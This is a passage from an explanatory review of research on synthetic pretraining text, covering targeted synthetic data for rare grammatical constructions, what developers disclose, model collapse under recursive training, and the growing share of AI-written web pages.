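| Model and topics | Declined to answer (%) | Checkable claims that were correct, when it answered (%) |
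|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, topics in the dataset | 20 | 82 |
| SYNTH, other topics | 67 | 62 |
| OLMoE, the same topics as in the first row | 1 | 83 |
| OLMoE, other topics | 7 | 81 |

Expanding the same articles a thousandfold taught the SYNTH model little about subjects they didn't cover, though its output often correctly indicated that it lacked the answer.

These results do not necessarily contradict Kang and colleagues, who found no purely synthetic corpus clearly better than web text, because the studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues tested how well students predict many kinds of human writing, but not whether they could answer questions. The SYNTH researchers tested question answering, in a format close to that of their training data, but did not compare students on predicting ordinary human text. A student could easily do well on one of these tests and poorly on the other.

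The methods also differ, because SYNTH's factual answers draw on human passages, which makes them more like rephrased text than like textbooks written from an outline. *It's All Training* attributes the weakness of earlier synthetic corpora to their reliance on a single template and presents its own variety of tasks as the remedy. This is plausible, but the researchers did not train a student on a less varied version of SYNTH. Testing the SYNTH students on the texts that Kang and colleagues used would show more directly whether the two results conflict.

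### Supplying rare constructions

Synthetic text usually contains fewer rare constructions than human text, but a developer can ask a model for a particular one. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (April 2026) used this to test whether small models fail at some points of grammar because they see too few examples.

The models were GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, trained for 20 passes over 100 million tokens of web text. The test used pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which was grammatical. A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. On 9 of the 67 constructions in the test, the model trained on web text alone scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

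For each of the nine, Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a new model after replacing 1% of the corpus with documents written by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Each document had to contain the target construction and use a randomly chosen genre and vocabulary, so that it read like ordinary writing. The million synthetic tokens included only about 3,000 examples of the construction. A control model was trained on a corpus with 1% synthetic text written without a target construction. The table shows four of the nine results, with invented examples.

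| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentence | Web text only (%) | 1% untargeted (%) | 1% targeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only the guests Anna invited ever came" / "The guests only Anna invited ever came" | 20.9 | 17.0 | 69.4 |
| "It is himself that Tom blamed" / "It is himself that blamed Tom" | 37.2 | 44.7 | 78.9 |
| "Should Anna ever leave?" / "Anna should ever leave" | 30.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| "The women who met Tom admired themselves" / "The women who met Tom admired himself" | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.0 |

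Scores rose by 12 to 49 points on every construction except the last in the table, though two remained below 50%. Average scores over the whole test generally held steady or rose slightly, so the added documents did not damage the models' grammar elsewhere. On the second construction, the small model far outscored Llama 3 70B, which reached 49.6% after training on more than 15 trillion tokens. Even when targeted text made up only 0.01% of the training data, with about 30 examples, the small model's score on that construction rose to 72.3%.

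The larger gains are convincing, but the smaller ones are less certain because untargeted text alone changed some scores by 7 to 11 points. The synthetic documents also followed templates for the same constructions as the test, so a model may have learned a narrow pattern rather than a general rule. And this remedy works only for gaps that somebody has identified, while many kinds of missing text go unnoticed.

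### What developers disclose

Few developers of 2026 models have disclosed how much of their pretraining text is synthetic. In a summary published under EU rules, OpenAI says that the training text for GPT-6 Astra exceeds 10 trillion tokens and includes synthetic data, but does not give the share. Californian law requires developers to state whether they used synthetic data, but the provision on this, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, does not require them to say how much. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic list synthetic data only as a general category in their disclosures under that law. NVIDIA likewise lists synthetic data among the sources for a Nemotron model trained on more than 20 trillion tokens.

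Some smaller developers have been more specific. A talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) put the synthetic share at 13% of the pretraining mix for a model called XS.2. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion are rephrased web text. The developers drew the model's 17 trillion training tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mix once, it made up about 40% of the mix. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of its 12.5 trillion tokens came from NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets, but those contain both human and synthetic text, so the figure doesn't give the synthetic share.

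Microsoft's Phi models popularised synthetic textbooks, but Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model deliberately pretrained without synthetic text, on 30 trillion tokens. The team also tried to remove AI-written pages from its web data, arguing that a model that imitates other models is harder to steer and less robust. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 97.0% of the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. Strong reasoning evidently does not require synthetic pretraining text, although the team reports no version of the model trained with it for comparison.

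## Repeated training on model output

In most of the experiments so far, a student trained on text written by a source model, and no further model trained on the student's output. If the student writes the training data for another student, and so on, each model inherits the gaps of all the earlier ones and can add its own. Model collapse is the progressive loss of rare cases and variety along such a chain. Chains can form on purpose, when a developer repeatedly trains a model on its own output, or by accident, when AI-written pages get into the web text used to train new models.

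### A chain of normal distributions

The simplest chain involves no language. Start with 100 numbers from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and fit a new bell curve to them. Draw 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, and repeat. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit such a curve, chooses the mean and variance that make the observed numbers most probable. For $n$ numbers, these are

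$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat\mu)^2.$$

This variance is slightly too small on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2,$$

or $0.99\,\sigma^2$ with 100 numbers. The same loss occurs in every round, so the expected variance is $0.99^{10}$, or 90% of the original, after 10 rounds and $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, after 100.

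A typical chain keeps less variance than this average, because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor and a few chains whose variance happens to grow raise the average. After 100 rounds, half of all chains have less than about 13% of the original variance.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance still tends to zero. In their simulation of 25 chains with 100 numbers per round, every chain narrowed, each around a different mean. The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to $n$, so a chain with a million numbers per round would take about ten thousand times as many rounds to narrow as one with 100.

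### Why rare cases go first

At the start of the chain, about one number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. Once the variance has dropped to 37% of its original value, numbers that extreme turn up about once in 1.4 million, assuming the mean has not moved. The share within one original standard deviation of the mean has risen from 68% to 90%.

Words disappear in a similar way. Suppose a model records only how often each word occurs in a corpus of $M$ words, and writes a new corpus of the same size from those frequencies. A word with frequency $q$ is missing from the new corpus with probability $(1-q)^M$. This is about 37% for a word that occurred once in the original corpus ($q = 1/M$), and about 0.005% for a word that occurred ten times. A missing word cannot return, because the next model gives it zero probability.

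Suresh and colleagues show that the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to its original count. The table gives the chance that a word is still in use, calculated from their formula for rare words.

| Occurrences in the original corpus | After 10 rounds (%) | After 100 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 |
| 10 | 82 | 18 |
| 100 | almost 100 | 86 |

Real language models never give a word zero probability and can learn about a rare word from similar ones, which should slow the loss of rare words. But low temperatures and top-$k$ sampling remove them faster than chance alone would.

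### The 2024 experiment

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made model collapse widely known. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The model then read the articles in blocks of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original, which was used to train the next model. The researchers continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

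Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced the model's perplexity on articles it had not trained on from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on synthetic text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance degraded only slightly. That setup also used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original articles may not account for the whole difference.

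The higher perplexity was visible in the generated text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with somewhat confused facts about church architecture, while the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models lost variety, mostly writing text to which the original model assigned high probability. They also accumulated errors and produced some sequences that the original model would never have written.

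The method used to generate text probably made the collapse worse. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the five most likely continuations at each step instead of drawing words at random, and this favours conventional text from the first generation on. Penalising repeated phrases did not help, and perplexity doubled.

### Keeping the earlier data

Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* objected that the models in the experiment trained only on synthetic text and nobody checked its quality, whereas AI companies use synthetic text to fill gaps in human data and check it with tests or human reviewers. The objection about checking applies to the whole experiment, but the one about discarding human data applies only to the version that kept none. The version that kept 10% of the human data supports this second objection, since performance there fell only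 a little.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when nobody throws anything away. Each model in their chain trains on the original data plus the output of all earlier models. For linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of $d$ inputs, they calculated the error exactly. Let $T$ be the number of examples added per round and $\sigma^2$ the noise in their labels. The error of the $n$th model is

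$$\text{replacing: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n, \qquad \text{accumulating: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}.$$

When new data replaces the old, each round adds the full noise of its batch to the existing error. If data accumulates instead, the $i$th batch is only $1/i$ of the training set, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The total never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the first model's error, however many rounds there are. The table gives the error relative to that of the first model. The middle column is for a training set that grows just as fast but comes entirely from the latest model.

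| Model in the chain | Replacing | Growing, all from the latest model | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

More data therefore helps, but only keeping the old data puts a limit on the error.

Experiments with text gave the same pattern. Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained chains of models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories. When each model trained only on the previous model's output, the loss on stories not used for training rose from one model to the next, and it rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When each model trained on the original stories plus the output of all earlier models, the loss stayed the same or fell. However, TinyStories is itself synthetic and narrower than human text, so the chains began with fewer rare cases to lose.

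The guarantee also allows an error up to 64% higher than the first model's. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. In a chain of models that generate pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly even with accumulation. The pictures still varied in major features such as gender but no longer showed glasses or accessories. The proof for linear regression does not cover the loss of rare details like these.

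The benefit of accumulating data depends on keeping the oldest batches as well as recent ones. In simulations, *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) found that training on the output of the last few models only delayed total collapse. When each model trained on the output of all its predecessors, the loss soon levelled off, and only one of 100 chains had collapsed completely after 500 generations, even with just ten samples per generation.

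It is unclear how much human data is needed. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) describes small, fixed shares of real data as insufficient, although 10% prevented most of the damage in the Wikipedia experiment, which ran for only nine generations. Researchers also define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for an error that grows without limit, while Shumailov and colleagues also count the early loss of rare cases. The chain of face pictures without glasses could therefore be in early collapse by the second definition even if its error is bounded.

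### Surface style and deeper syntax

Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, argues that what happens to a structure depends more on its kind than on its rarity, whereas theories of collapse usually describe a general narrowing in which the rarest things disappear first. Liu had five models, with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each generate 3,000 short texts and train on them, then repeated this without adding human text until there were eleven generations, counting the original.

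Liu tracked 17 text features and gave each a depth from 0 to 3, according to how many nested grammatical relations it needs. Connectives such as "however" have depth 0, and passives and questions have depth 2. In GPT-2's text, connectives more than doubled, hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44%, and dashes rose by 29%. Question marks fell by 92%, and parentheses, passives and subjunctives ("if she were here") each fell by more than half.

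Common measures of complexity did not show these losses. Words became longer, vocabulary became more varied and the average depth of the sentence trees rose by 45%. The later sentences were long chains of clauses with "however" and "some argue". Averages had the same weakness in the comparisons of synthetic and human text.

The other models followed GPT-2 only in part. The table shows the average change in frequency for the four models with published figures.

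| Depth of feature | GPT-2 (%) | Pythia, 410 million (%) | Pythia, 1.4 billion (%) | Pythia, 2.8 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +25 | +252 | +200 | +345 |
| 1 | −10 | +79 | +50 | +51 |
| 2 | −47 | +25 | +131 | −3 |
| 3 | −53 | −71 | −44 | +4 |

Deep structures collapsed clearly in GPT-2, but in the Pythia models the average for depth 2 rose or hardly changed. Most of the 131% rise comes from one model that began using many more parentheses, and without them the rise is 12%. The models share a rough ordering, in which surface features decline less than deep ones. Across all five models, the rank correlation between depth and rate of decline was 0.54, compared with 0.23 for frequency. The correlation for GPT-2 alone was 0.37, which is not statistically significant with only 17 features. When GPT-2 trained on fresh human text instead, the correlation was close to zero, so the pattern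 comes from self-training.

The growth of surface features also depended on the sampling settings. When Liu sampled words without restriction, features at every depth became rarer over five generations, by about 11% at depths 0 and 1 and 27% at depth 2. With tighter sampling than in the main experiment, nearly everything declined. The prompts may have contributed too, because all 32 opened plain statements, which pull the text towards essays and away from questions. The study is good evidence that the losses are uneven, but weaker evidence that deep syntax always disappears or that surface style always grows.

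### Collapse as cultural evolution

Human languages also pass from one learner to the next. In laboratory experiments on iterated learning, one person learns an invented language, and the next person learns it from what the first produces. The language becomes more regular because irregular forms are harder to learn. It eventually becomes too simple to express much unless people have to communicate with it as well as learn it, in which case it keeps a systematic relation between form and meaning.

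In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) looked for the same pattern in chains of Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Using a fresh copy each time separates the effect of the data from changes that build up inside a single model.

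To measure how systematic the language was, Guo's team tested whether sentences with similar meanings also had similar grammar. For example, "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The nurse handed a form to the patient" match in both respects. For Llama 2, the score on this test rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A steady loss of information would not produce the early rise. The first generations may have removed noise from the human text, so the team repeated the experiment with artificial text that was already completely regular. The score still rose before falling, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is weak evidence against that explanation.

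Filtering gave clearer results. Keeping a random 70% of the passages in each generation made almost no difference, and the final score was 0.33. Keeping the 70% that a larger model rated best for answering questions, consistency and summarising held the score at 0.48. Guo and colleagues see these ratings as a substitute for the need to communicate. The results also support the objection that the 2024 experiment included no checks, although the larger model brought in outside knowledge that a closed chain would not have.

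In these chains, rare grammatical constructions lost much more variety than common ones. The researchers divided 50 constructions into four groups by frequency. After ten generations, the rarest group retained 32% of its variety and the most common group 88%. This conflicts with Liu's finding that frequency is a weak predictor, though Liu tested far fewer features. Rare constructions such as "It was Anna who called" also tend to be complex or to depend on context, so it is hard to tell which property makes them vulnerable.

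Irregular past forms fell by 43% in the Llama 2 chain. Rare ones such as "wrung" became regular by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived. In Liu's GPT-2 chain, irregular past forms fell by 52% and regular ones rose by 80%. Liu attributes these changes to syntactic depth, because irregular verbs occurred more often in embedded clauses, but the results also fit a general tendency to make verbs regular, which is a simpler explanation.

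### Repeated tuning without collapse

A developer who trains a model repeatedly wants each version to be better than the last. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) first looked at which skills change. After Llama 3 8B trained on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems, some of its strong skills, such as handling money, improved, while some weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling, got worse. A model that writes its own training problems tends to write ones that use skills it already has.

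Their method, KITE, therefore starts from the model's mistakes. A statistical method from educational testing estimates which skills the model lacks, and the model writes new questions on those skills. To make the questions less conventional, KITE changes the probability $q(v)$ of each possible next word $v$ according to its rank $r(v)$, where the likeliest word has rank 1:

$$q'(v) \propto q(v)\, r(v)^{\alpha}.$$

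With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the fourth likeliest word becomes twice as probable relative to the likeliest one.

The model then answers each question several times. If all the answers mean the same thing, the question is probably too easy, or the model is confidently wrong. If the answers vary widely, the question may be too hard. KITE keeps the questions in between, where the model gives a few different plausible answers. GPT-5-mini checks the answers, and KITE adds the new examples to the human data and all earlier synthetic data. Each version of the model trains on this whole collection from the same starting point.

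The table shows average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge after five rounds. In Self-Instruct, an older method, the model writes new tasks from a few examples without looking for its own weaknesses.

| Model | Before training | Human data only | Human data and Self-Instruct | Human data and KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
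| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

KITE improved every model by about 2 points, but that was less than 1 point more than the gain from human data alone. Every model did slightly worse with Self-Instruct data added than with human data alone. In a longer run with Llama 3.2, KITE's scores kept rising for nine rounds, by smaller and smaller amounts.

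These experiments do not show that a model can improve indefinitely by itself. The human data stayed in the training set throughout, which guards against severe collapse, and an outside model, GPT-5-mini, supplied correct answers. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a way of learning from a stronger model. The choice of questions still mattered. GPT-5-mini checked the answers for every synthetic method in the same way, yet without the step that looks for weak skills, Llama 3 8B averaged 43.2, no better than before training.

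### How much of the web is model-written

Developers choose what to put into a chain like KITE's, but they have less control over what other people publish. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the web now contains model-written text. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 from Common Crawl, the archive behind many pretraining datasets. They corrected for the many mistakes AI detectors make by estimating error rates on texts of known origin and pages from before 2022.

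By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It varied considerably by type of page.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text (%) |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8 |
| No English | 17.0 |
| .com addresses | 29.5 |
| .edu addresses | 6.1 |
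| .gov addresses | 5.8 |
| Sites with the most important incoming links | 11.6 |
| Sites with the least important incoming links | 27.5 |

The correction is imperfect, since the method still finds AI text on about 2% of pages from December 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The total also includes pages that a person wrote and a model only edited. 404 Media's *Study Finds A Third of New Websites are AI-Generated* reports a higher figure because it counts only new sites, while a crawl also contains many older pages.

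A developer's training set may contain much less AI text than the crawl it comes from. Pablo Villalobos, a researcher, told Transformer that filters for spam and poor writing should also remove poor AI text. Giving more weight to well-connected sites would reduce the share further. But a quality filter may not catch fluent AI text, which may be just as uniform as poor AI text.

Visokay and colleagues expect that, in the extreme case, future models will write less like people and more like earlier models. They measured how common AI text is but didn't test how it affects models trained on it. The 2026 experiments on repeated training had mixed results. Models that trained only on their own output lost variety within ten generations, and unselected synthetic examples lowered the scores of Luo's models by 0.5 to 0.9 points even when the training data included human text. Selected examples helped,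 and in the pretraining studies a moderate share of rephrased text worked better than web text alone. In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which text was synthetic. To measure the harm directly, researchers could pretrain one model on a web crawl that includes AI-written pages and another on the same crawl without them.

The web resembles the accumulating chains more than the replacing ones, because old pages mostly stay in the archives when new ones appear. Human text also makes up a larger share of the web than it did of the training data in those experiments. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' chains, the original data made up only half of the second model's training set and a fifth of the fifth model's, while about three quarters of crawled pages showed no AI text in 2026. Common Crawl's archives go back to 2008, so developers can return to pages from before language models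 were in wide use. But those pages contain nothing about later events, and a growing share of the available text about those events comes from models.
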